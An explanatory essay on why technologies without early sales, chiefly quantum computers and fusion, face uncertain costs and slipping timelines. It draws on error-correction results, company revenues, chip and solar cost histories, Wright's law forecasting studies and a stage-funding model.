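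Google's quantum computing group did so on time. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the group became the first to reduce the logical error rate by increasing the code distance from 3 to 5. The group published results for distance 7 in 2025. On its later chip, Willow, the logical error rate roughly halved with each increase in distance. Under the surface-code rule, this means that physical errors were at about half the threshold. A machine of that quality would be near the 0.5 percent row of the table and would need thousands of physical qubits for each highly reliable logical qubit.

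*Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports a similar improvement with code distance, but only in selected areas of an IBM processor that outside researchers can use over the internet.

The largest improvement per step so far came in October 2026 from the American company Quantinuum. Its Helios computer uses 98 charged barium atoms, which it can move so that any two interact. The team used the colour code, a relative of the surface code. In each run they prepared a logical qubit, checked it for errors 20 times and read it out. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports about 550 logical errors per million rounds of checking at distance 3, 38 at distance 5 and 5 at distance 7. Errors therefore fell about twelvefold per step, compared with twofold on Google's chip. Quantinuum (2026) describes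 the distance-7 error rate as 100 times lower than the best published result on any other kind of hardware.

That figure rests on very few failures. At distance 7 the logical qubit failed in 3 of 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be from 3 to 9 errors per million rounds. The team also did all its decoding after the experiment. A working computer has to decode as it runs, because later operations depend on the results. The tests suggest that faster decoders could keep up with Helios, though the neural networks would lose some accuracy.

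Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). This assumes that the twelvefold improvement will continue for about six more steps, far beyond anything the company has measured. A colour code of that size needs 271 qubits per logical qubit, so the projection seems to leave out most of the helper qubits, which made up nearly half the qubits in the experiment.

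All these experiments mainly tested memory, and storing information is easier than calculating with it. When Quantinuum's team performed simple operations on two logical qubits at distance 5, about 7 in 100,000 went wrong. Helios had too few qubits to repeat this at distance 7. The operations also came from a restricted set that ordinary computers can imitate efficiently, and a useful program needs harder ones as well. Steven Flammia, a physicist at Virginia Tech who did not take part, called the result impressive but said it remained to be seen whether error rates would stay as low during more complex operations.

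### Beating an ordinary computer on a problem worth paying for

Eisert and Preskill set three conditions for a useful application. A quantum computer of achievable size must be able to run it efficiently. There must be a persuasive argument that any ordinary computer would take far longer. And the answer must matter to somebody regardless of how it was computed.

Quantum computers may already satisfy the first two. In 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes, as IT-Online's *Researchers achieve quantum advantage* (2026) reports. The team showed that many leading methods for simulating it on ordinary computers would take prohibitively long. They also designed the calculation so that they could check its accuracy without the strong assumptions about the hardware that earlier experiments of this kind required. But the task was a variant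 of random circuit sampling, in which the computer generates patterns that are hard to reproduce and are useful only for testing quantum computers.

Quantum computers must beat a rising standard, because ordinary computers and their programs also improve. IBM's 127-qubit simulation of a magnetic material, published in 2023, initially looked like evidence that quantum computers were already useful, but other researchers quickly matched its results on ordinary computers. Researchers also partly matched a simulation by the Canadian company D-Wave in this way.

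The evidence that quantum computers will help is weakest for some of the applications that would interest the most companies. For many scheduling and routing problems, the best proven quantum method reduces a search of a million steps to about a thousand. Quantum computers run so much more slowly than ordinary ones that Eisert and Preskill do not expect this reduction to be useful for decades. In machine learning, loading large amounts of ordinary data into a quantum computer may take long enough to cancel any gain. The case for simulating molecules and materials is stronger, although ordinary methods already handle many of those problems well.

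Today's machines can also run without error correction. Researchers repeat a calculation many times, for example with different amounts of added noise, and estimate what a noiseless machine would have produced. The number of repetitions grows exponentially with the size of the calculation, so this works only for short ones. Eisert and Preskill think the method might soon handle calculations of 10,000 operations and perhaps produce a marginally useful result.

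### The deadline that passed

In 2019 the National Academies committee wrote that developing commercial applications for these uncorrected machines by the early 2020s would be "essential" to starting a virtuous cycle like the chip industry's. Without such applications, it thought, research might decline significantly unless governments paid for it.

Oliver also said that companies needed something to sell. Vacuum tubes and transistors had earned money outside computing, in radios and amplifiers. He saw no such market for superconducting qubits, except possibly quantum sensing, which uses quantum systems as measuring instruments.

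Eisert and Preskill wrote in 2025 that quantum computers without error correction had found no immediate practical uses. Oliver had hoped for an error-correction experiment, which came within five years. He had also hoped that such machines would solve real-world problems, which they have not yet done.

But research did not decline. Error rates for two-qubit operations fell from several percent to between 0.1 and 0.5 percent on leading machines, and the field passed the error-correction threshold with almost no income from useful computation. The committee was probably right that the field would need outside money, but early sales were not essential to the progress of the last seven years. They may still be essential for million-qubit machines, which would cost far more.

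### A prediction about funding

The question of who would pay for a long wait came up well before 2019. In June 2003, eight researchers at a conference in Santa Fe debated whether quantum computing was a dream or a reality. The transcript, published in *Dreams versus Reality* (Doering, Caves and colleagues, 2003), includes a warning that the speakers argued for the sake of a lively debate and may not have held the views they expressed.

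At that time the threshold looked hard to reach. Daniel Lidar, an optimist, put it at about one error in 10,000 operations, and Laszlo Kish, a skeptic, thought it might be one in a million. Carlton Caves, another optimist, said that newer designs might raise it to 1 percent, which the surface code has since done. Theorists therefore contributed part of the progress towards passing the threshold, by finding methods that tolerate error rates a hundred times higher than Lidar had assumed.

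Caves guessed that a rudimentary but scalable machine would take 10 to 15 years, a useful simulator 20 to 30 and a general-purpose computer 50. He joked that physicists who say ten years hope the funders will forget the estimate before the time is up.

Julio Gea-Banacloche, a physicist at the University of Arkansas, argued that if a large quantum computer was 20 or 30 years away, agencies would clearly not keep up their current funding for that long. Howard Brandt, of the US Army Research Laboratory, replied that governments had supported fusion for decades despite its distant goal. Gea-Banacloche thought the comparison was poor because a fusion reactor would supply energy for many purposes, while a large quantum computer had only one strategically important use, breaking encryption. He expected that within 30 years people would have replaced the encryption it could break.

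More than twenty years later, his prediction about funding has proved wrong. In 2018 the United States passed a law providing $1.2 billion for quantum research. In 2026 Quantinuum received a $100 million award from the Department of Commerce. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has admitted the American firm IonQ to the final stage of a programme that could bring it up to $300 million. Private investors, whom the debaters hardly discussed, have put in much more.

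Gea-Banacloche was right about encryption, though. The US standards agency published the first replacements for vulnerable methods in 2024, and organisations are starting to adopt them. The agencies still kept funding the research, perhaps because messages intercepted today could be decoded later. Competition between countries may be another reason, and the National Academies cited it as grounds for continued American support. Agencies and scientists also valued simulation, which Lidar had insisted was a second major use.

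Brandt's analogy with fusion was only partly reassuring, because American fusion budgets fell far after 1984. Governments may continue to support a distant goal but pay much less for it. Quantum computing has not yet had such a decline in funding, and private money would not necessarily protect it from one.

### What quantum firms sell

IonQ, which builds computers from trapped charged atoms, reported $173.8 million of revenue for the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Of this, $83.5 million came from SkyWater, a chip manufacturer IonQ had recently bought (IonQ, 2026). SkyWater's customers include other quantum companies, so part of its revenue comes from competitors' research budgets. The remaining $90.3 million came from IonQ's own sales of computers, networking, security products and sensors. The company's announcement lists the prices of several new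 contracts but does not break down the $90.3 million by product.

| Customer | What it is buying | Price |
|---|---|---|
| SDT | A quantum computer and a quantum memory system | $33 million |
| DARPA | 25 optical atomic clocks | $28 million |
| Florida International University | A quantum computer | $25 million |
| Congruity360 | Security against future quantum codebreaking | $8.2 million |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Research on quantum networks | $7.5 million |

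More than half of the $102 million total is for contracts that include a computer. None of that money pays for the answer to a particular problem. A university can use a quantum computer for teaching and research even if an ordinary machine would solve every problem faster, so these sales are not evidence that the machines have passed the economic threshold. They bring in revenue at each level of performance, as an incremental technology would, but only while customers expect later machines to be useful.

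Quantinuum's revenue is smaller and comes closer to payment for computation. Quantinuum (2026) reported $9.1 million for the same quarter, up from $2.7 million a year earlier. Most of it came from online access to its machines and from research and other services, according to MarketBeat's *What Quantinuum (QNT) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026), and governments accounted for the majority. Even the paid access is probably mostly for experiments. A large financial institution has signed the company's biggest ever access contract, which runs through to Apollo, an error-corrected machine planned for 2029, so the customer is paying partly for a computer that does not yet exist.

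Neither company could pay for its research from these sales. Quantinuum spent $97.5 million on research and development in the quarter, nearly eleven times its revenue. IonQ announced a profit of $564 million, but RTTNews' *IonQ Swings To Q3 Profit; Raises FY26 Revenue Outlook* (2026) reports that this included a paper gain of $896 million on warrants, which are rights to buy the company's shares. Without that gain, IonQ would have lost about $330 million. In October it raised $2 billion, about four times its expected 2026 revenue, by selling new shares. Quantinuum had $1.94 billion in cash at the end of September and expects revenue of $31 million to $34 million this year.

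### Sensors as a side business

Qubits are hard to build because small disturbances affect them, and the same sensitivity makes quantum systems good measuring instruments. An atomic clock keeps time by tuning a signal to the frequency at which atoms change state. Companies have sold such clocks since the 1950s, and navigation satellites carry them. Customers can use each improvement in accuracy, so quantum sensing pays off step by step.

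IonQ's contract with DARPA shows how this market can develop. The first 25 clocks cost an average of $1.1 million each, and DARPA has an option on 100 production models for $30 million, or $300,000 each. The first price may include development work, but IonQ can expect to sell more clocks as the cost falls.

Oliver's suggestion that sensing might give quantum companies something to sell was therefore reasonable, but progress in sensing may not transfer to computing. The most accurate clocks use many of the same lasers and atom-trapping techniques as IonQ's computers, but they do not need hundreds of thousands of qubits or an error-correcting code, which are the hardest parts of a large quantum computer. Fusion companies that sell neutrons are in much the same position.

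### A threshold or a staircase

Eisert and Preskill expect useful applications of quantum computers to expand gradually. They describe machines that can reliably perform a million operations, then a billion, then a trillion, and they think each level will allow new uses. On this view, quantum computing has a series of economic thresholds, with some customers at each one.

The surface-code rule partly supports the idea, because each step after the first takes relatively few additional resources. The figures in the table are for a physical error rate of 0.1 percent and a logical error rate low enough for about one error in the whole calculation.

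| Reliable operations | Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 | 160 |
| 1 billion | 15 | 450 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 880 |

A calculation a million times longer needs only about five and a half times as many physical qubits per logical qubit, although operating on the logical qubits requires additional physical qubits. A company that could build and sell the first machine would have a fairly clear technical route to the next one.

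The harder question is whether enough people would pay for the first one. Thomas Wong, a physicist at Creighton University, estimated that known useful applications would need around 100 logical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA. At 160 physical qubits per logical qubit, that would take about 16,000 physical qubits, more than 160 times as many as Helios has.

Eisert and Preskill expect the first users to be scientists, initially those who study materials and later chemists. At one computing centre run by the US Department of Energy, the most common method for approximating the behaviour of electrons in chemistry and materials science already takes up more than 30 percent of computer time. Quantum computers would be used only where that method and others fail, and Eisert and Preskill consider their value to industry much harder to predict.

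Revenue from early, less capable quantum computers may therefore come from research budgets. At the prices in IonQ's recent contracts, selling one computer each to 20 universities or laboratories would bring in roughly $500 million, a quarter of what the company raised from investors in October.

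## Computer chips and solar panels: how each generation paid for the next

Governments were the first large customers for computer chips and solar cells, just as they are now for quantum computers, and they paid prices that few other buyers would have accepted. But the early chips and cells were already useful, since chips from 1962 could help steer a missile and solar cells from 1958 could power a satellite. Manufacturers then found larger groups of customers with less money to spend, although solar manufacturers depended on subsidies for much longer.

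### Chips, from missiles to phones

A chip, or integrated circuit, puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it separately in 1958 and 1959. Early chips cost far more than the separate components they replaced, so most manufacturers of electronic equipment had no reason to buy them. But missiles and spacecraft needed small, light and reliable electronics, so the US Air Force bought chips for the Minuteman II missile, and NASA bought them for the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft.

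| Year | Average price of a chip | US chip sales | Military share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | $79 million | 72% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% |

Military spending on chips rose from $4 million to about $115 million over these six years, but other customers' spending grew faster. Fairchild encouraged those customers in 1964 by offering some chips for less than the price of the equivalent separate components, and for less than the chips then cost to make. Its managers bet, correctly, that large orders would bring the cost down.

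Calculators created a mass market for chips. Hewlett-Packard's first pocket calculator cost $395 in 1972, and by 1976 a basic calculator from another manufacturer cost less than $20. In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom ordered a set of chips from Intel, then a small start-up. Intel's engineers proposed a single general-purpose processor in place of several specialised chips. Intel later paid Busicom $60,000 for the right to sell the processor to other customers, and put it on the market in 1971. A descendant of that chip ran IBM's first personal computer, which went on sale in 1981 from $1,565.

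By the 1990s, sales of personal computers were paying for new chip factories. In 1995 Intel spent about $3.6 billion of its $16.2 billion revenue on plant and equipment and $1.3 billion on research. Phone sales later took over much of this role. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, had revenue of about $57 billion in 2021, 44 percent of it from smartphone chips. It spent about $30 billion on factories and equipment that year. The National Academies hoped quantum computing could copy this virtuous cycle.

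Chip sales did not always cover the cost of the next generation. In the recession of 1982, IBM paid $250 million for 12 percent of Intel, partly to protect an important supplier. Governments also paid when they wanted a domestic industry to catch up with foreign rivals. Japan's government funded part of a joint research programme in the late 1970s, and the US Defense Department put about $100 million a year into a similar one from 1987. Taiwan's government provided almost half of TSMC's starting capital. But private customers supplied most of the industry's income from the late 1960s on.

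### Solar cells, from satellites to the grid

Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). Enough cells to power a 100-watt bulb in full sunlight would have cost more than $25,000 in 1956 dollars.

Solar cells got their first practical use on the Vanguard I satellite, launched in 1958. One of its transmitters ran on a battery that lasted about three months, and the other ran on solar cells and worked until 1964. No one could replace a battery in orbit, so satellite builders would pay very high prices for a few watts of solar power.

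In the early 1970s a company backed by Exxon cut the price of solar panels from about $100 a watt to $20, partly by using silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected. It sold the panels to the owners of offshore oil platforms, navigation buoys and remote communications equipment. At that price, solar power was much too expensive for a house with a grid connection, but it was a good deal for an oil company that would otherwise have to send a boat to change heavy batteries. These commercial sales, along with US government purchases and research funding, kept a small industry in business.

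The next market, home rooftops, existed because of government subsidies. Japan began a programme in 1994 that initially covered about half the cost of a home system. A German law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar electricity at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the wholesale price, with electricity customers paying the difference through their bills. Chinese manufacturers built large factories to supply this demand, with help from state banks and local governments. Few homeowners would have bought panels at full price, and the remote sites were probably too small a market to support factories of that size. The commercial feedback loop therefore depended mainly on government support between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s.

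By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen to $0.82 a watt, about 1/2,330 of the 1956 price after adjusting for inflation. In 2014 a developer bid to sell electricity from a solar plant in Dubai for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Farmer and Lafond call a record low. Solar power could now compete for ordinary electricity customers in sunny places without a special tariff, though many governments continued to support it.

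### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Wright's law says that

cost = C₁ × x^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, which is a learning rate of 20 percent. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its starting value.

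Ten doublings mean making about a thousand times as many units, which is much easier with small products. The energy that solar panels supply grew by 44 percent a year for thirty years, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). If total production grows at that rate, ten doublings take about 19 years. A manufacturer of fusion plants would have to build more than a thousand plants to reach ten doublings. ARPA-E's cost target assumed only ten plants, or 3.3 doublings, which at a 20 percent learning rate would cut the cost to about 48 percent of the first plant's.

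### How niche markets cover the early losses

A new product usually costs more at first than ordinary buyers will pay, and under Wright's law its cost falls only if somebody makes more of it. Buyers in a niche market, a small group with an unusual need, will pay a high price for a product that most people would reject. Their orders can take the product through its first few doublings of cumulative production.

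Suppose a solar panel costs $8 a watt once manufacturers have made a million watts, the cost falls 20 percent each time total production doubles, and ordinary buyers will pay $2 a watt. The cost reaches $2 when manufacturers have made about 74 million watts. Making the 73 million watts after the first million costs about $207 million, of which ordinary buyers would pay about $146 million. Investors or taxpayers would have to cover the remaining $61 million. If satellite builders and oil companies buy the first 14 million of those 73 million watts at full cost, the gap shrinks to about $26 million.

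A niche market helps a technology most when the work done for it also improves the product for the next market. Making solar panels cheaper for buoys also made them cheaper for roofs. The work on fusion companies' neutron sources and quantum companies' clocks does less to improve fusion power plants and quantum computers.

### Whether sales make costs fall

Costs and production can move together without production causing the savings, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Way and colleagues describe a model by the economist William Nordhaus that shows how misleading this can be. Suppose general scientific progress cuts costs by 5 percent a year, and demand grows by 10 percent a year, plus 1 percent for every 1 percent cut in price. Production then grows by about 15 percent a year. A plot of cost against total production would show a learning rate of about 21 percent,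 even though manufacturers had learned nothing from making more.

If costs would have fallen anyway, early sales did less to bring them down than the histories of chips and solar cells suggest. The best evidence on this comes from American military production in the Second World War. The government ordered as many tanks and aircraft as it needed to win, whatever they cost, so falling prices did not drive the orders. Production also rose steeply and then collapsed when the war ended, which makes it easier to separate its effect on costs from a steady trend over time. François Lafond and colleagues found that production and the time trend each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, as Way and colleagues report.

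Production therefore seems to reduce costs, but by less than a simple plot of cost against production suggests. The wartime study cannot show how much of the other half of the cost decline depended on earlier sales. Chip companies paid for much of their research out of revenue, so sales may also have funded some of what looks like general progress in chips.

### How well cost curves predict

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data available at a past date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Wright's law predicted best, closely followed by a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well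 but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

Wright's law and Moore's law gave similar forecasts because production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling (Wright's law) is also a fixed percentage fall per year (Moore's law). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two usually erred in the same direction.

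The expected error was larger for forecasts further ahead. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

Farmer and Lafond explained why errors grow in this way. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with a trend: each year it changes by the usual percentage plus an unpredictable shock, and the shocks add up. If a forecaster looks τ years ahead using m past yearly changes, the expected squared error, measured against the technology's usual yearly variation, is

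(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the last bracket comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, and it grows faster. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, mainly because good and bad years tend to come in runs. With a correction for that, the formula matched the errors of more than 6,000 forecasts on 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead.

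Their method, applied to solar modules in 2013, gives a middle forecast of about $0.15 a watt for 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to $1.10. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling modules for around $0.10 a watt, so the middle forecast was somewhat cautious, but its error was well within the range that the method predicts.

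### Curves against experts

Energy modellers did much worse on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over the ten years, that was a fall of about 80 percent, compared with 23 percent in the average projection. Many of the models already used Wright's law, but the modellers had added minimum prices and limits on how fast solar power could spread. Actual prices repeatedly fell below those minimums.

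The modellers presented these figures as projections under certain assumptions, not as forecasts. Way and colleagues also gave their method an advantage in their own tests by supplying the production figures for the later years. The results show that Wright's law predicts cost well when future sales are known, but a real forecaster has to predict the sales too.

Jing Meng and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly in 2021, using forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* reports that the middle forecasts from cost data were closer to the real cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The ranges from cost data were much more likely to contain the real cost. But even the data-based methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The forecasts looked at most ten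 years ahead. One of Meng's co-authors cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered a single period and energy technologies whose costs tend to move together.

Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) write in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts' forecasts of technology are often seriously overconfident.

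### Why an unsold product has no curve

To use Wright's law, a forecaster needs a product's cost at several levels of production. No such figures exist for a product that nobody has yet made for sale. Nagy and colleagues accepted a technology only if it had at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production. Farmer and Lafond's formula needs at least four yearly changes in cost, and it gives poor results with so few. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the typical error with five yearly changes is about twice as large as with sixteen.

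Commercial fusion plants have no such record. An engineer can estimate what the first plant will cost, but the learning rate depends on how the cost changes afterwards. Researchers sometimes borrow a learning rate from similar products. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex each component was and how much manufacturers had to customise it, then matched the answers to the learning rates of existing technologies. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, 83 to 100 percent of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. But all three were already on sale, and the method assumes that someone will buy the early units.

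Wright's law also cannot predict when a product will become possible. It can estimate what the hundredth fusion plant will cost relative to the first, but not when engineers will build the first. Nor can it predict when AGI will become possible, however much AI companies earn from their present products.

### The technologies missing from the data

One objection to these studies is that they mainly include successes. Companies and governments rarely publish decades of prices for a product that failed early, so requiring ten years of data excludes most failures. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and then removed the 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power. They made that choice using each technology's full record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Their results held up when they removed half the technologies at random, but this test could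 not correct for the missing failures because it sampled only from the successes.

The objection is right about technologies in general. Way and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority do not get much cheaper after inflation, and that the cost of carbon capture has not declined in 50 years of commercial use. They claim only that once a technology has been getting cheaper for years, it usually continues to. The objection is weaker against that claim, because the tests included technologies whose progress slowed or briefly reversed. It still has some force, since a technology that got cheaper for five years and then vanished from the market would be missing from the tests.

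Intel and Texas Instruments were among the companies selling magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data, in the late 1970s. It had niche customers who needed storage that could survive rough handling. Disk drives and ordinary memory chips improved faster, and most manufacturers gave up on bubble memory in the 1980s.

Nuclear power survived and had large revenues, but its costs rose. Commercial plants have sold electricity since 1956, and over the following decades the cost of electricity from new American plants roughly doubled or tripled. In 1960 both nuclear power and solar cells had paying customers, and nuclear power had the larger market, so a forecaster who looked only at sales would have wrongly expected nuclear power to become the cheap one.

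## Why completion dates slip when nothing can be sold on the way

Early sales can help a developer finish sooner, although they do not guarantee that the technology gets cheaper, as nuclear power shows. They bring in money, production experience and feedback from users, and they reduce the need to impress funders with an early date. The effect of the money is the easiest to calculate.

### A model with eight stages

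The model below uses invented numbers. A project has eight stages, which cost 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 units of money, 255 in total. Governments or investors provide 10 units a year, and the developer finishes each stage before starting the next.

If the developer can sell nothing until the end, the work takes 255 ÷ 10 = 25.5 years. Now suppose that each finished stage gives the developer a product to sell. Each year, sales of the newest product bring in half of what its stage cost, and the developer spends all of this on the next stage. After the seventh stage, which cost 64 units, the developer can spend 10 + 32 = 42 units a year, so the eighth stage takes about three years instead of almost thirteen. The whole project takes about 9.8 years.

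| | No sales | Reinvested sales |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the original eight stages | 25.5 years | 9.8 years |
| Delay from an unforeseen ninth stage costing 256 | 25.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Delay if outside funding halves after stage six | 19.2 years | 1.0 year |

Sales make the planned work about two and a half times faster, but they shorten the delays far more, because sales income grows with each stage and outside funding does not. By the time the ninth stage turns up, the developer with sales has 74 units a year to spend on it, while the developer without sales has 10. Losing 5 units of outside funding halves the budget of the developer without sales but cuts the other's by only 12 to 19 percent.

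Without sales, a stage that costs C takes C ÷ 10 years, so each stage takes twice as long as the one before. With sales, the previous stage cost C ÷ 2 and earns C ÷ 4 a year, so the new one takes

C ÷ (10 + C ÷ 4)

years, which is always less than four, however expensive the stage.

The same formulas can produce a receding timeline if planners always believe that the next stage is the last and then find another after it. Without sales, they finish stage seven after 12.7 years and promise success in another 12.8. They finish stage eight after 25.5 years and promise success in another 25.6. The promised wait is always about as long as the project has already lasted, which is how Turchi remembers the briefings on fusion. The close match depends on costs doubling at each stage, and nobody has shown that fusion's costs did.

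Planners who had sales along the way would still miscount the stages every time, but their goal would never be more than four years away because reinvesting the sales revenue would shorten each delay.

### What the model assumes

The model's most important assumption is that the developer spends its revenue on the original goal. A real company may spend the money on advertising, dividends or a more attractive version of its current product. If only a fifth of the reinvested revenue in the example goes to the next stage, the project takes 18.4 years instead of 9.8, and the unforeseen ninth stage adds 11.2 years instead of 3.5.

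Buyers must also keep paying more for better versions. If they are content with the stage-four product and revenue stops rising there, the project takes 18.5 years. The developer has customers and a steady income but saves less than half the time it could have.

The model has no minimum time for a stage, so more money always means faster work. In practice, physicists have needed 10 to 15 years to get a new fusion machine close to its best performance, and doubling their salaries would not have halved that time. The model also assumes that outside funding is the same whether or not the developer has sales. Real investors may prefer a company with customers, which would widen the gap, while a government may decide that such a company no longer needs its help.

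### Money

Small early sales shorten a project only modestly. If the developer in the model can sell nothing until stage six, the project takes 11.8 years, two years longer than with sales from the start. Outside funders can easily pay for the first five stages, which cost 31 units in total, but struggle with the last two, which cost 192.

This fits the history of quantum computing, where research budgets and private investment grew without sales and were enough to get several machines past the error-correction threshold. It also suggests that income from magnets or neutrons will do little to speed up a fusion company's schedule unless that income is roughly as large as the cost of a power plant.

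Outside funders can also leave for reasons unrelated to the research. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* describes how US spending on energy research rose after the oil crises of the 1970s and fell steadily during the 1980s. Oil had become much cheaper by 1986, the year the government closed its Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which had supported large fuel projects that industry would not fund alone. A drop in the oil price is unrelated to how close a laboratory is to success. The American fusion budget also fell in the 1980s, and planners had warned in 1976 that a practical plant might never be built if funding was too low.

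A company usually has many customers, each with its own reasons for buying, so they are unlikely to all leave at once because of one election or one failed experiment. Sales can still fall, as Intel found in the recession of 1982.

### Production experience

A company that sells its product has to keep making it. Its workers get faster, its suppliers learn what it needs and its engineers find out which parts fail. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, an essay on how promises steer research, cites the economist Brian Arthur's list of reasons why a technology improves as more people adopt it, which includes larger production and learning by using. The essay also paraphrases the sociologist Bruno Latour's remark that a technology becomes efficient because people use it, not the other way round.

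Fusion researchers have rarely built the same large machine twice. Each was a new design, often decades after the last, so much of what the builders learned about welding, assembly and suppliers was out of date by the time anyone needed it again.

A developer with enough money can get some of this experience without customers, by building many copies. In 1944 the managers of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of a small Navy plant for enriching uranium. Commercial companies seldom have the money to build so many copies before their first sale.

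The stage model leaves out production experience. Each stage costs the same with or without sales, so the table probably understates the advantage of selling early. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the best study of Wright's law, on wartime production, attributed only about half of the fall in costs to experience. Experience helps most when the next version resembles the current one.

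### Customer tests

Customers use a product in places and ways its designers did not think of, and some of them improve it. The essay on promises cites the management scholar Eric von Hippel, who found that users produced many of the innovations in mountain biking, kite surfing and software. Complaints and modifications show a company what is wrong while the product is still small and fairly cheap to change. In the model, this feedback might reveal the missing stage at stage five instead of after stage eight.

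People working on a threshold project find such problems late because, until then, they have nothing like the real product to test. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, planned to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as if from a gun. They had tested tiny samples of plutonium made in a particle accelerator. In April 1944 they received the first plutonium from a reactor, the kind they would have to use in the bomb, and found that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often. The chain reaction would have started before the two pieces met, and the bomb would have fizzled. By July they had given up on the gun design for plutonium.

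However, customers test a product only for the job they bought it to do. Printers who bought early copying machines could tell the manufacturer a lot about making master plates, and perhaps something about what an office would tolerate. Likewise, users of IonQ's atomic clocks won't discover what goes wrong when a company tries to control a million qubits.

### The incentive to promise near dates

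A company without a product has no sales to show when it asks for money, so it has to rely on promises about the future. According to the essay on promises, funders have to believe a promise before anyone has delivered anything, and research fields compete for the same money. Promoters therefore usually give a reason for urgency, such as the danger of falling behind another country.

Since the late 1990s, sociologists have studied how such expectations arise and what effects they have. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter especially before a technology reaches the market, when investment must continue although nobody has yet demonstrated the technology's practical value. They interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s, geneticists learned to alter pigs so that the human immune system would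 be less likely to attack their tissue. One leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996.

The trials did not happen, and by the time of the interviews almost everyone involved thought the early hopes had been naive. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, which had cloned Dolly the sheep, thought stem cell research was heading for the same disappointment because people were looking for money and "the pressure is to hype". A kidney surgeon who had also seen the pig organs fail thought stem cells would meet fewer obstacles. Surgeons first transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient in 2024, 28 years after the date the company had hoped for.

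Brown and Michael explain such differences with an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that people who produce knowledge are often less certain of it than people who only use it. Laboratory scientists see the failed experiments, while patients and investors mostly see the announcements. A scientist who founds a company may be cautious in the laboratory and confident in front of investors without feeling any contradiction.

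Entrepreneurs also have a financial reason to make confident predictions, because they can gain from a rising share price long before the promised product is due. Investors and patients bear most of the loss if it never arrives. The essay on promises makes a related complaint about the "hype cycle", a popular business diagram in which excitement over a new technology always gives way to disappointment and then to steady progress. If disappointment is treated as a natural phase, nobody has to answer for the promise that led to it.

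Brown and Michael quote only a handful of people, recalling events from several years before, so their study shows how the incentive works but not how common it is. Physicists have at least been frank about the incentive. In the 2003 debate that Doering and colleagues published, Carlton Caves's joke about ten-year forecasts that funders are meant to forget was part of a longer guide. He said that a one-year forecast is reliable, but the work will probably take two to five years, and that a forecast of more than thirty years means the speaker has no idea and somebody insisted on a number.

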